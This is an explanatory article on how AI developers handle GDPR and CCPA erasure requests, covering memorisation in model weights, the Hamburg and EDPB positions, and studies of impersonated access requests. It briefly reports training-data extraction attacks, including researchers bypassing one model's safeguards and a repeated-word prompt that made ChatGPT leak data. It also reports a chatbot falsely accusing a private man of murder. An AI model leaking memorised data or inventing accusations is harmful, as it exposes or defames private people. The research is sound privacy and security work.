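# Erasing a person's data from trained AI models without asking for more personal data

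## What an erasure request to an AI developer involves

An erasure request is a person's request that an organisation delete the personal data it holds about them. In the European Union, the right to make one comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. California and several other American states give people similar rights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which Europe's privacy regulators coordinate, counts the GDPR right among the most frequently exercised data protection rights. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports more than 500 final decisions about it in one public register.

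A shop that receives an erasure request looks up the customer's record and deletes it. A company that trains AI models has a harder job. It may hold text gathered from web pages about people who have never dealt with it, with no labels showing whom the text is about. Some of that text may also have left traces in a model, which has no records to look up. To act on a request, the developer may have to work out who is asking, find the data, remove it and show that it is gone. Each step can leave the developer with more personal data about the person than it had before the request.

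### Personal data and where a developer holds it

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It need not include a name; a username, a photograph or a few details that together point to one individual are enough. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must answer the request. With AI there may be several controllers. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical chain of data supplier, model developer, distributor and the host that runs the model for users. Any of these may hold a copy of the data or the model.

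A person's data can sit in four places:

- The training set, which is the collection of text, images or other material from which the model learned. These are ordinary files, though there may be billions of them.
- The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces.
- Retrieved documents. Many chatbots look things up while composing an answer, on the web or in a database that someone has attached to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
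- Account and chat records: a user's login details, and whatever users have typed, which may well concern other people. The host often stores these, and some companies train later models on them.

It is hard to tell from outside whether personal data is in the training set, the model or an attached database. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, points out that a person may believe a model contains data about them when the answer came from a web search. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) therefore treats the three separately and directs requests about a database to whoever attached it.

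The weights are the odd case, because of memorisation: a model's storing of training data in its weights in such a way that someone can draw some of it out again. In training, a language model predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next word becomes more probable. Over many passages this mostly produces general patterns of language and fact. Sometimes, though, the weights come to fit one passage so closely that the model, given the opening words, will continue with the rest, exactly or nearly so. There is still no line in the model that a developer could find and delete. Training spreads the contribution of each example across the parameters, and according to the CNIL methods for tracing it are still a matter of research. Nor does the training set settle what the model has kept. Grasshoff and colleagues stress that a model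 may fail to memorise a given example, and may equally produce statements about a person that appear nowhere in its training data, by inference or by plain invention. So a chatbot's accurate sentence about someone is weak evidence of memorisation, and a failure to get anything out of it is weak evidence that nothing is there. (Whether weights count as personal data at all is a matter of dispute among regulators.)

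In a fictional case, Ana, a private person living in the EU, described an illness on a public forum years ago under her own name. Two other sites copied the post. An AI developer scraped it, meaning a program automatically copied it along with millions of other pages, and the developer's chatbot will now reproduce part of it for anyone who types a suitable opening. Ana has no account with the developer, so it has no password or payment record to verify her identity. The training set also contains a good deal about a local politician with the same name.

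### The right and its limits

Ana cannot have her data erased merely because she would like it gone. Article 17 applies only on one of six grounds, which the EDPB lists:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or processed them;
- the person has withdrawn consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person has successfully objected to the processing, or objects to direct marketing;
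- the processing was unlawful;
- another law obliges the controller to erase the data;
- the controller collected the data from a child, with consent, in offering an online service.

Ana can't base her request on withdrawing consent, because she never gave the developer any. Two other grounds look more useful. The GDPR gives health data special protection, and one of the CNIL's examples of a valid request is a person pointing out that a controller holds such data about them without a justification. The developer might reply that Ana made the post public herself, which the GDPR recognises as a justification in some circumstances. If the developer relies on its "legitimate interests", Ana could instead object for reasons to do with her own situation, and the developer would have to stop processing the data unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

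A controller may also refuse a request under five exceptions, which apply where it needs the data for: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or an official task; public health; archiving, research or statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair; or legal claims. None obviously applies to Ana's post, but the freedom of expression exception might well apply to much of what the model can produce about the politician.

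With a trained model, the CNIL would also weigh the sensitivity of the data, and the harm if they came out, against the feasibility and expense of removing them. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that properly informs people about public roles, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the other, a model built for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the controller must in principle propose a remedy. Ana's situation is much closer to the claimant's. Controllers find these judgements hard even without AI. In 2025, 32 European regulators examined how organisations handle erasure, with answers from 764 controllers, and the EDPB reported misuse of the exceptions as one of seven recurring problems.

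The controller must respond without undue delay and within one month of receiving the request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has received many requests, provided it tells the person about the extension. Three months may still be too short to retrain a large model, and the CNIL accepts that a developer may filter the chatbot's answers until the next training run. The controller must also report the erasure to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

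California's equivalent is the deletion right in the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a 2018 law that covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data trading. Its deadlines are looser. The state privacy agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (CPPA, 2026) require a business to acknowledge a request within 10 business days and respond within 45 calendar days, or 90 if it explains the delay. These periods start the day the request arrives, regardless of how long the business takes to verify the requester.

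A Californian in Ana's position would have much less to rely on. The CCPA has so far covered only data that a business collected from the person, not data it scraped or bought elsewhere. Senate Bill 923 removes that limit. The governor approved it on 27 September 2026, as LegiScan's *CA SB923* records, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sourcepoint's *California’s 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026). But the CCPA's definition of personal information also excludes "publicly available" information, and SB 923 does not change that. Part of this exclusion covers information that a person disclosed without restricting the audience and that someone else then passed on. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923* (2026), this part allows businesses to keep any data they scrape from the internet. A second bill would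 have deleted this part, but it stalled in committee in August 2026, as LegiScan's *CA SB435* shows. Even that bill might not have helped with Ana's post, because the exclusion also covers anything a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public themselves.

### Five steps, and the data that each can add

Handling a request takes five steps: the developer receives it, checks the requester, locates the data, removes it and confirms the result.

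To make her request, Ana has to write from some address and describe what she wants erased. The developer, which previously had her post only as one unlabelled passage among billions, now has her name, her email address and her statement that the post about the illness is hers, which is arguably more revealing than anything in the training set. The CPPA regulations require a business to keep records of requests and responses for at least 24 months, although a log of the dates, the nature of the request, how it arrived and what the business answered is enough.

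The requester might be Ana, an impersonator or the politician. An identity check is any step the developer takes to test whether the requester is entitled to make the request. The obvious check is to ask for a copy of a passport, but that would add a photograph, a date of birth and a document number to the data the developer holds. The politician has the same name as Ana, so a passport in that name wouldn't show which of them wrote the post. How much proof the law lets a developer demand is a separate question.

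Locating the data tends to require more information from the requester, because a search for Ana's name will also bring up the politician. The CNIL recommends that developers tell people in advance which further details would help, such as a username, the address of the web page or an image, or the prompts that make the chatbot reveal the data. These details may all be new to the developer, which can use them only to handle the request. Testing the model produces more data, since the developer has to prompt it about Ana's illness and read the answers, some of which may concern other people. The GDPR does not require developers to prepare for future requests by keeping names and labels in the training set that they would otherwise have removed. In the CNIL's example, an organisation that ought to blur the faces in a set of photographs need not keep them visible so that people can later find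 themselves.

If the developer finds all three copies of the post and deletes them from the training set, the trained model does not change. The developer can retrain it on the remaining data, try to alter the existing weights (unlearning), or leave the weights alone and filter the answers. Retraining is possible only if the developer has kept the training set, including everyone else's data. A filter may use a blocklist of people or facts to keep out of answers, but the developer then has to store a record of who asked to be left out. The CNIL prefers general rules that catch personal data of any kind, partly because a blocklist can change a chatbot's answers enough for an outsider to identify the people on it.

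Deleted data can also come back. The forum and the two copying sites are still online, so the next scrape will collect the post again unless the developer has kept something to recognise it by. California's Senate Bill 923 lets a business that got the data from someone other than the person keep a record of the request and the "minimum data necessary" to make sure the data stay deleted, as quoted by CalMatters. CalPrivacy, the state privacy agency, calls this a suppression list in *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). For Ana, the minimum might be three web addresses or a copy of the post, and the difference matters a great deal to her because a copy would preserve what she wants deleted.

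Finally, the developer tells Ana what it has done, and ideally whether it removed her post from the training set, the model or both. If it wants to check that the removal worked, the natural test is to prompt the model with the first half of the post and see whether it still produces the second half. But a developer that keeps the post for this test has not fully erased it. The notices to other companies raise a similar problem, since a recipient cannot delete Ana's post without learning which post it is.

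### Wrongly granted requests

Ana might also send an access request, which asks for a copy of the data an organisation holds about the requester (Article 15 of the GDPR). Sending this first is sensible because it could show whether there is anything to erase. The two requests look alike when they arrive, so a developer could easily put both through the same identity check, even though a mistake does very different damage in each case.

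If an impersonator's access request succeeds, the developer gives a stranger Ana's medical history, and the disclosure cannot be undone. According to the CNIL, a full reply can include extracts from the training set, what the developer knows of their sources, and examples of the model's answers that contain her data. If the impersonator's erasure request succeeds instead, the developer removes or hides a post that Ana would probably prefer it not to have, and the original stays on the forum. California's rules reflect this difference. Under the CPPA regulations, a business that cannot verify a requester must not disclose specific pieces of personal information, but it "may" refuse to delete. It must still take reasonable measures against unauthorised deletion.

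Wrongful erasure can also cause harm. An account holder could lose years of conversations that exist nowhere else, and the CPPA regulations give family photographs as an example of data whose deletion may call for a stricter check. Someone posing as the politician could get accurate information about a public official removed from the chatbot, which would harm the public. A filter that blocks Ana's name would remove the same information by accident. A developer can quickly take a name off a filter, but a deleted chat history is gone unless a backup survives.

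A careless reply to an erasure request can also leak data. If the developer replies that it has found and deleted a post about Ana's illness, an impersonator who had only guessed that she was ill now knows it. A safer reply would confirm that the developer has dealt with the web addresses in the request and add no information that the requester had not already supplied.

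## Whether a trained model contains personal data

Even if the developer deletes all three copies of Ana's post from the training set, its chatbot can still reproduce the post from the weights. She has a claim over the weights only if they contain personal data about her, and European regulators disagree about whether a language model's weights ever do. Hamburg's data protection authority thinks they don't, while the EDPB thinks they sometimes do and expects a developer that claims its model contains no personal data to show it.

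### The argument that weights hold no personal data

The Hamburg authority goes by its German initials, HmbBfDI. The HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) is a discussion paper, so it binds nobody, but it sets out the argument in full. It has four premises:

- A language model stores no text. It holds fragments of words, in the form of numbers, and mathematical relationships between them.
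- Information is personal data only if it relates to a particular person. The fragments and their relationships reflect patterns of language and relate to nobody.
- Models do sometimes produce text that matches their training data, but a match can be a coincidence.
- Extracting training data on purpose takes skill, money and access to the training set, and may be illegal. EU case law disregards ways of identifying people that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate effort.

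It follows that storing a language model is not processing personal data, and that nobody can demand erasure from one. Ana could still have her post deleted from the training set, because training on personal data must respect people's rights. She could also exercise her rights over any data about her that users type into the chatbot or that it produces. In support of its view, the HmbBfDI cites Denmark's authority, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report containing only aggregate results.

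The premise about fragments is accurate as a description. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. In the HmbBfDI's example, the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would make *Mühe*, the German for "effort"). But an ordinary text file is also a string of numbers standing for small pieces of text, so the question is whether someone can get the pieces back in the right order. The HmbBfDI replies that a model is unlike an encrypted file because no key would restore the whole training set. That is true, but Ana is asking about only one post.

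A model might state a short fact correctly by luck, such as someone's home town, but it won't reproduce a long passage that way, such as two sentences of a forum post. A model generates text one token at a time, so the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model has learned only general patterns and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.3, which is generous. It will then produce a particular 50-token passage about once in 10<sup>26</sup> attempts. If training on that passage has raised each probability to 0.99, the model will produce it in about 60% of attempts.

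### Evidence from extraction

Researchers have extracted passages of this kind for years. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some of these appeared in only one training document, though a string could occur many times within that document. GPT-2 was not fine-tuned for a specific task, although the HmbBfDI describes extraction as something that happens with models that are. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered thousands of training passages, mainly by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

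More recent studies have mostly used books, because researchers can easily check the results. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability that models would continue a book correctly when given the preceding 50 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to produce the next 50 tokens at least half the time, but little of most other books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models on the same novel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of it nearly word for word on request. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. All four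 models date from 2025 and have newer successors, to which these percentages may not apply.

It is less clear how much this helps Ana, because the web holds a vast number of quotations from Harry Potter but only three copies of her post. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes the middle position that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorised because they occurred often in training. That probably excludes most private people's forum posts. But even one memorised post casts doubt on the Hamburg argument that the weights never contain personal data, and the chatbot does reproduce part of Ana's post.

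The premise about effort also looks weak in Ana's case. The HmbBfDI objects that the $200 figure left out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. The researchers needed that comparison to show how much ChatGPT had memorised in general. To check one post, Ana or anyone else who can find the forum needs only the post. The developer already has the training set, and the legal test counts the controller's own means as well as a stranger's. The legal objection concerns people who deliberately overcome technical protections, so it does not cover a user who types the opening of the post.

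The remaining premise, that weights do not relate to anyone, is a question of law and the strongest part of the argument. The HmbBfDI finds that the things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each have the function of pointing to a particular person or their property. No weight in a model has that function. However, in the exam case (*Nowak*, 2017) the court held that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and function is close to purpose alone. If the weights reliably turn the first line of Ana's post into the rest of it, they arguably relate to her by content and by effect. The HmbBfDI's own example of a library card supports this reading. The number on the card is personal data for anyone who can look it up in the library's database, and VISCHER suggests that a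 prompt is likewise the key to what a model has memorised.

### The EDPB's test

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, noting that national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed in December. It rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and replaces it with a test for each case. A model is anonymous only if two things are both true of every person whose data went into training:

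- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model is insignificant;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, is insignificant.

To decide whether a model contains personal data, regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain such data from it, given the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information that would help. The same model may therefore be judged differently if it is on a public website than if only a company's employees can use it. Some models always count as containing personal data because their purpose is to supply it, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

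The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", and the chance of extracting personal data depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a prompt brings out Ana's post once in 1,000 answers, someone who runs it once will almost certainly not see the post, but someone who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A script can easily run the prompt that many times, although the person using it would first need a reason to try that prompt.

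Measures that act on a model's answers may reduce what people can obtain through queries, but the EDPB notes that they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting personal data. So a developer can't make a model anonymous just by filtering its chatbot's answers. Tests against well-known attacks provide evidence only about those attacks. If the developer's documents don't convince a regulator that it took effective measures, the regulator may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

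The CNIL follows the same test and holds that people can exercise their rights over a model that fails it. This doesn't settle whose rights apply, because a model fails as soon as one person's phone number is too easy to extract, even if it doesn't contain the data of everyone else in the training set. The sensible reading, close to VISCHER's, is that once a model fails, anyone's request has to be considered, and the outcome depends on whether the requester's own data can be extracted.

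The opinion carries more weight than the Hamburg paper because the EDPB can overrule a national authority that departs from one of its opinions, although courts remain free to disagree with the EDPB. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, has since accepted the opinion's factual basis. When it opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025), but it did not rule on what the law requires.

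Courts have come closest to the question in copyright cases. GEMA, a German music rights society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the company's models had memorised the lyrics and that memorisation was itself a form of copying. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. These were first-instance decisions about different kinds of model, and neither court applied the GDPR. The Munich judgment is still in tension with the Hamburg view, because the court treated text that a model can reproduce as text that the model contains.

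### Three hard cases

Ana's post is an example of **a fact the model reproduces word for word**. The HmbBfDI would treat the chatbot's answer as personal data, but not the weights that produced it. Under the EDPB's test, the weights are not anonymous if there is a realistic chance that the model will output the post. There is such a chance here, because a suitable opening is enough to prompt it and anyone can copy the first line of the public post.

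**A fact the model infers from other people's data.** Suppose the developer had never scraped Ana's post. A user pastes in some of her recent messages, in which she mentions constant tiredness and the name of a medicine, and asks what is wrong with her. The chatbot correctly names the illness by combining the messages with what it learned from medical articles and other patients. Models are good at such inferences. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models comments by Reddit users and asked them to infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

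The answer about Ana and the user's messages are both personal data. But the training set contains nothing about her to delete, and a model retrained from scratch would make the same inference. The EDPB's test does not cover this case either, because it applies only to people whose data the developer used in training. Her claim is therefore against whoever runs the chatbot, over the messages and the answer, and the HmbBfDI would also direct her there.

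Deciding whether the model contains Ana's personal data is harder if her data *was* in the training set. The EDPB accepts that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically, but still counts it as personal data. A developer would then have to work out whether an answer about her illness came from her post, from other people's, or from both, and may be unable to tell.

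A model can generate false statements about a real person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. According to the complaint that the privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed for him with Norway's data protection authority, the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the two boys was close to a real one.

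The complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, under which a controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggests a fine. Holmen had first complained to OpenAI directly and received what noyb calls a template answer.

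The correct details suggest that the model had learned something about Holmen, but they could also match by chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and families with three sons are not rare. The model could have produced the murder accusation without any document accusing him, and if there was none, erasing his data from the training set would remove at most the true details. Under the EDPB's approach, the weights might still contain personal data about him, but only if his data was used in training, which nobody outside OpenAI can easily establish. The HmbBfDI's approach is simpler. Its paper discusses a chatbot that gives someone false information about themselves, and concludes that they can demand access, correction and, where it applies, erasure for the input and output.

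Correcting a model's answers about a person can easily require more personal data. To train a model to answer correctly about Holmen, OpenAI would need details about a private family that it has no other reason to hold. Training the model to decline questions about people it has little reliable information on would avoid this, and would also protect people who have not complained.

OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT that it had since updated, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb acknowledged that a newer model with web search might be less likely to repeat the story. noyb had also argued that the Norwegian authority should handle the case because OpenAI's decisions were actually made in the United States, but the Irish authority has taken over as lead regulator. In late November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed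 the complaint, its case page still listed the complaint as pending, with no update since June 2025.

### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. An addition to Article 4(1) of the GDPR would have established that information is not necessarily personal data for one organisation just because another could identify the person. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026), which supports the change, describes the test as whether the organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone. The Commission linked the proposal to a September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice on pseudonymised data, in which names are replaced by codes or similar.

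This change would have helped some holders of AI models more than others. A company that downloads a model and has never seen the training set could argue that it has no realistic way to identify anyone from the weights. The developer, which has the training set, would find that harder to argue, and so would any company whose own chatbot attaches Ana's name to her illness. The change would not have settled the dispute with Hamburg, because it concerned who can identify a person, while the HmbBfDI's main argument is that weights do not relate to a person at all.

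The change now looks unlikely to pass in that form. The Council, which represents the member states, had dropped it from a draft by February 2026, according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor also opposed it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October the Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition.

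The European Parliament must settle its position before negotiations between the institutions can start. In July its members discussed a first draft report, which MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes as strengthening privacy protections. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. For now, the definition that the HmbBfDI and the EDPB were both interpreting still applies.

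### What the developer must do for Ana

If her request is valid, the developer must delete the three copies from the training set and stop the chatbot from reproducing the post, whichever regulator is right. On the Hamburg view, the developer can then leave the weights unchanged for as long as it uses the model.

Under the view shared by the EDPB and the CNIL, the controller must also deal with the model's weights. It could test the model for Ana's post and show that the likelihood of extracting it is insignificant. If it cannot show this, it would have to retrain or alter the model, or use a filter if retraining or altering the model would be disproportionate. Ana should not have to prove that the model memorised her post, because the controller must demonstrate compliance.

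The developer has less to do under the Hamburg view, but that view isn't clearly better for minimizing Ana's data. If the post stays in the weights, the developer may have to keep a blocklist entry for it until it retires the model. A developer that removes the post instead can delete any copy it kept for the removal and the test afterward.

The difference is largest if the developer has published the model's weights. Other people can then run the model without the developer's filter, and it may output Ana's post. On the Hamburg view, people who download the model hold no personal data until it outputs the post. On the EDPB's view, they may have held it since the download, and the developer's duty to tell recipients about an erasure could then extend to them.

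## Abuse of access and erasure requests

Suppose the developer receives an email asking it to erase everything it holds about Ana. The sender might not be Ana. This would be impersonation, which means sending a request in another person's name without authority. Or the sender might really be Ana but want something that the right does not exist to provide, such as a refusal for which she can claim damages. This would be a bad-faith request. An identity check can stop only impersonation. Someone who acts in bad faith under their own name will pass any check, and a stricter one just gives the developer more data about them. (The same goes for a real person who tries to damage a model through erasure requests, a risk that belongs with approximate unlearning.)

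Most of the evidence concerns impersonation, and nearly all of it comes from access requests. These are easier to study because a researcher knows a false request has worked as soon as the organisation sends back someone else's data.

### How often impersonation works

*GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019) reports the best-known experiment. Knerr volunteered as the victim and stayed out of the correspondence. Starting with only basic public information about her, the simulated attacker wrote to about 150 organisations in her name. Slightly more than half of them held data about her. Of these, about a quarter, or roughly 20 organisations, sent sensitive data without checking who was asking. Another 15% asked for proof that an attacker could easily have forged or stolen. About 40% asked for something this attacker could not provide, most often a login or a message from the email address on file.

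The attacker obtained Knerr's US Social Security number and ten digits of a payment card number. A security company that collects leaked passwords sent the attacker some of hers, which still worked on at least ten accounts, including one at an online bank. Knerr had never heard of this company. Of the organizations in these studies, it is probably the most similar to an AI developer, because it had gathered data from the web about people with whom it had no relationship.

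For *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR 'Right of Access'* (2019), Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues in Belgium impersonated two of the co-authors in requests to 55 organisations. Fifteen handed over personal data. The researchers needed an altered image of an identity card to get data from eight of these, while the other seven gave way to persuasion or accepted details that anyone could find online. Fourteen organisations took requests only through a page behind the customer's login, and none of them leaked anything. This is encouraging for people who have an account with a developer, but it doesn't help Ana, who has none. Some replies also included data about other people with the same or a similar name. A developer could easily make that mistake with Ana and the politician, even if the request was genuine.

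The two studies differ on which industries are careful. Pavur and Knerr had the impression that banks and airlines did better than most, but four of the five financial institutions in the Belgian study failed. Both samples are too small to settle the question.

In a larger test published in 2020, Bufalieri and colleagues used an invented customer to test 326 organisations. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (Di Martino, Meers and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the other experiments. In the 2020 test, 16% of the organisations initially asked for proof that the requester controlled the customer's email account, and the researchers persuaded 6% of all the organisations to drop that demand. Another 28% never responded. The same review covers *GDPiRated* (2019), which used letters as well as emails and found even weaker checks by post.

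These studies mostly counted the organisations that failed. *From Shield to Sword*, published in *Information Systems Research*, examined how much an attacker could learn about one person by going from organisation to organisation. The study had three volunteers: a professor with a lot of information online, a research associate with average habits, and a security specialist who used pseudonyms and separate email addresses wherever possible. Six people with no practical experience of this kind of deception played the attackers, starting with only each volunteer's name and workplace. Between November 2020 and February 2021 they drafted 718 access requests: 298 in the professor's name, 206 in the associate's and 214 in the specialist's. They worked in three rounds and could use what they learned in one round in the next. To keep the experiment legal, the volunteers sent the requests themselves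 and looked through the replies before the attackers saw them.

The paper lists when the attackers obtained each of eight private details: home address, date of birth, place of birth, personal email address, personal phone number, bank account number, identity card number and driving licence number. By the end they had all eight for the professor and the associate, and four for the security specialist, including the bank account number. They had found three of the professor's details online before sending anything.

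The paper describes the amounts of data as similar for all three volunteers and argues that further rounds would have closed the remaining gap. That may be right, but four details instead of eight is still a substantial difference. Organisations leaked fewer of the specialist's details largely because the specialist had given them less real data.

### Why organisations were deceived

Some organisations did not check the requester's identity. A local energy supplier sent out the security specialist's bank account number and electricity bills although only the name in the request matched its records. An outside data protection specialist had handled the request.

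Other organizations had a sound procedure but abandoned it when something unusual happened. One of the associate's former insurers posted its reply to the address on file, which would have kept the data from the attackers. But the associate had moved and the letter came back, so an employee emailed all the data to the attackers instead. In the study by Pavur and Knerr, a large gaming company asked for a login, then dropped the requirement when the attacker claimed to have forgotten the password.

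*From Shield to Sword* also reports interviews with 21 data protection officers, who oversee their organisations' compliance with the GDPR. All of them tended to assume that a request was genuine. Several found it hard to reconcile strict identity checks with their legal duty to help people exercise their rights, and one called identity verification "a double-edged sword". Most were unsure what the law required, so the attackers could negotiate what counted as a reasonable check. The one-month deadline added pressure, especially where the data was scattered across several systems. AI developers face the same pressures, and their data is harder to search.

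Some leaks were not the organisation's fault. A controller has to answer an access request even if it holds nothing about the person, and a series of such answers can reveal by elimination which company the person uses. An organisation that asks for three details and then discloses a fourth may also have followed the law, but an impersonator can now use the fourth detail elsewhere. A date of birth is therefore poor evidence of identity, because once one careless organisation discloses it, an impersonator can use it at all the others. A customer number is better because it is useful only to the company that issued it.

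If an AI developer confirmed only that Ana's name appears somewhere in its training set, it would reveal little, since the same is probably true of most people who have posted online under their own names.

### Whether organisations fix the problem

After the 2019 experiment, the Belgian researchers told the 15 organisations how they had failed and what to do about it. Two years later, they tried again with 40 of the organisations that handled requests by hand. They impersonated five university employees and began with a registered letter instead of an email.

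This time 17 organisations disclosed data. Eight were among the original 15, and nine had not disclosed data before, although three of those nine had ignored the request in 2019. Nine organisations had said after the first experiment that they would take the advice into account, but six of them were still vulnerable.

The researchers had changed their approach, so the increase from 15 to 17 does not show that practice got worse. But an organisation that followed their main advice, to deal only with someone who controls the email address on file, would have passed either test. One company rewrote its procedure, appointed a data protection officer and started phoning people to confirm their requests. Another told the researchers that its budget had allowed only small changes.

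### Real cases, and the limits of the experiments

All of these victims had consented or were invented, and there are few records of real impersonation. Di Martino and colleagues asked three data protection officers whether they had seen any. Two had not. The third, at a company with more than €1 billion in annual revenue, described two cases. In one, somebody repeatedly sent access requests using another person's email address. In the other, a divorced person tried to obtain their former partner's data. This is weak evidence that abuse is rare, because an organisation that sends data to an impersonator usually doesn't know it has.

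The experiments mostly simulated strangers, so they probably understate the risk from former partners, as in the divorce case. A former partner may know someone's date of birth, old addresses and habits, and may still be able to answer the home telephone. The simulated attackers were also deliberately weak. None of them hacked an email account, and only some of the studies used altered identity documents.

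In other respects the results may be out of date. The Belgian experiment began in October 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, and the most recent requests were sent during the pandemic, when many staff worked from home. The recipients were also mostly shops, banks, transport companies and similar organisations. None of the studies covered AI developers as a group. Their percentages therefore don't show how often a developer would be deceived, but the reasons the organisations were deceived are a better guide to that risk.

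### What carries over to erasure

None of these researchers was trying to get data erased, but some organisations erased it anyway. About 3% of those holding data about Knerr, only two or three organisations, misread the access request as a request for removal and deleted her account without further checks. In the 2021 experiment, a retailer claimed not to have received the registered letter and deleted the volunteer's data when the researchers followed up.

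An organisation with a weak check on access requests probably also has a weak check on erasure requests, since the same people often handle both under the same deadline. It may also receive many more erasure requests than access requests. The company that reported the divorce case had received between 100 and 200 access requests in nearly three years, but between 1,200 and 1,600 requests in total, counting those to correct or erase data.

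Unlike a false access request, a false erasure request gives the sender nothing to sell or use against another company, so an identity thief has little reason to send one. It would appeal more to someone with a grudge, such as a former partner, or someone who wants information to disappear.

A successful access request can also make a false erasure request easier. In *From Shield to Sword*, a games and electronics retailer disclosed the security specialist's date of birth and then added the attackers' email address to the specialist's customer account as a legitimate alternative. The attackers could then have passed an email address check for any request, including one to delete the account. A developer that receives a request from an unfamiliar address should therefore confirm the change through the old address before adding the new one to an existing account.

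### True information removed on false grounds

Search engines have dealt with false removal requests for much longer than AI developers. The best public records concern copyright, because Google sends copies of many copyright notices to Lumen, a research archive. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, described more than 30,000 notices that seemed to belong to an organised campaign. The senders claimed that articles had been copied from earlier pages, but those pages were backdated copies of the articles. In 2023 the journalists' network Forbidden Stories reported that Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation management company, had used false copyright complaints to hide unflattering coverage of its clients.

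These cases show that people will pay to have accurate information removed and that false claims sometimes get it removed. But they are not evidence of how often people abuse the GDPR in this way, because copyright notices follow different rules and their recipients have to decide a different question.

An identity check would have done little about the underlying problem, because the person who benefits from the removal is often real and entitled to make a request. The politician who shares Ana's name can ask the developer to erase a report of a genuine scandal without impersonating anyone. The developer has to look at the information itself to decide whether the exception for freedom of expression applies.

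If the politician claims that the report is false, the developer has to decide whom to believe. In a 2022 case about Google's search results, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that someone who asks for delisting because information is inaccurate must supply evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate, but only evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. The search engine does not have to investigate the claim itself. A similar rule would suit AI developers, though the court has not extended it to them.

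Wrongful removal may be harder to notice in a chatbot than in a search engine. When Google delists a page for searches on someone's name, the page stays online and other searches can still find it. When a chatbot omits a scandal from its answer, the user has no sign that anything is missing. Google publishes figures on the delisting requests it receives, with anonymised examples of its decisions. An AI developer could do the same without naming anyone, and outsiders could then look for suspicious patterns.

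### Requests made in bad faith

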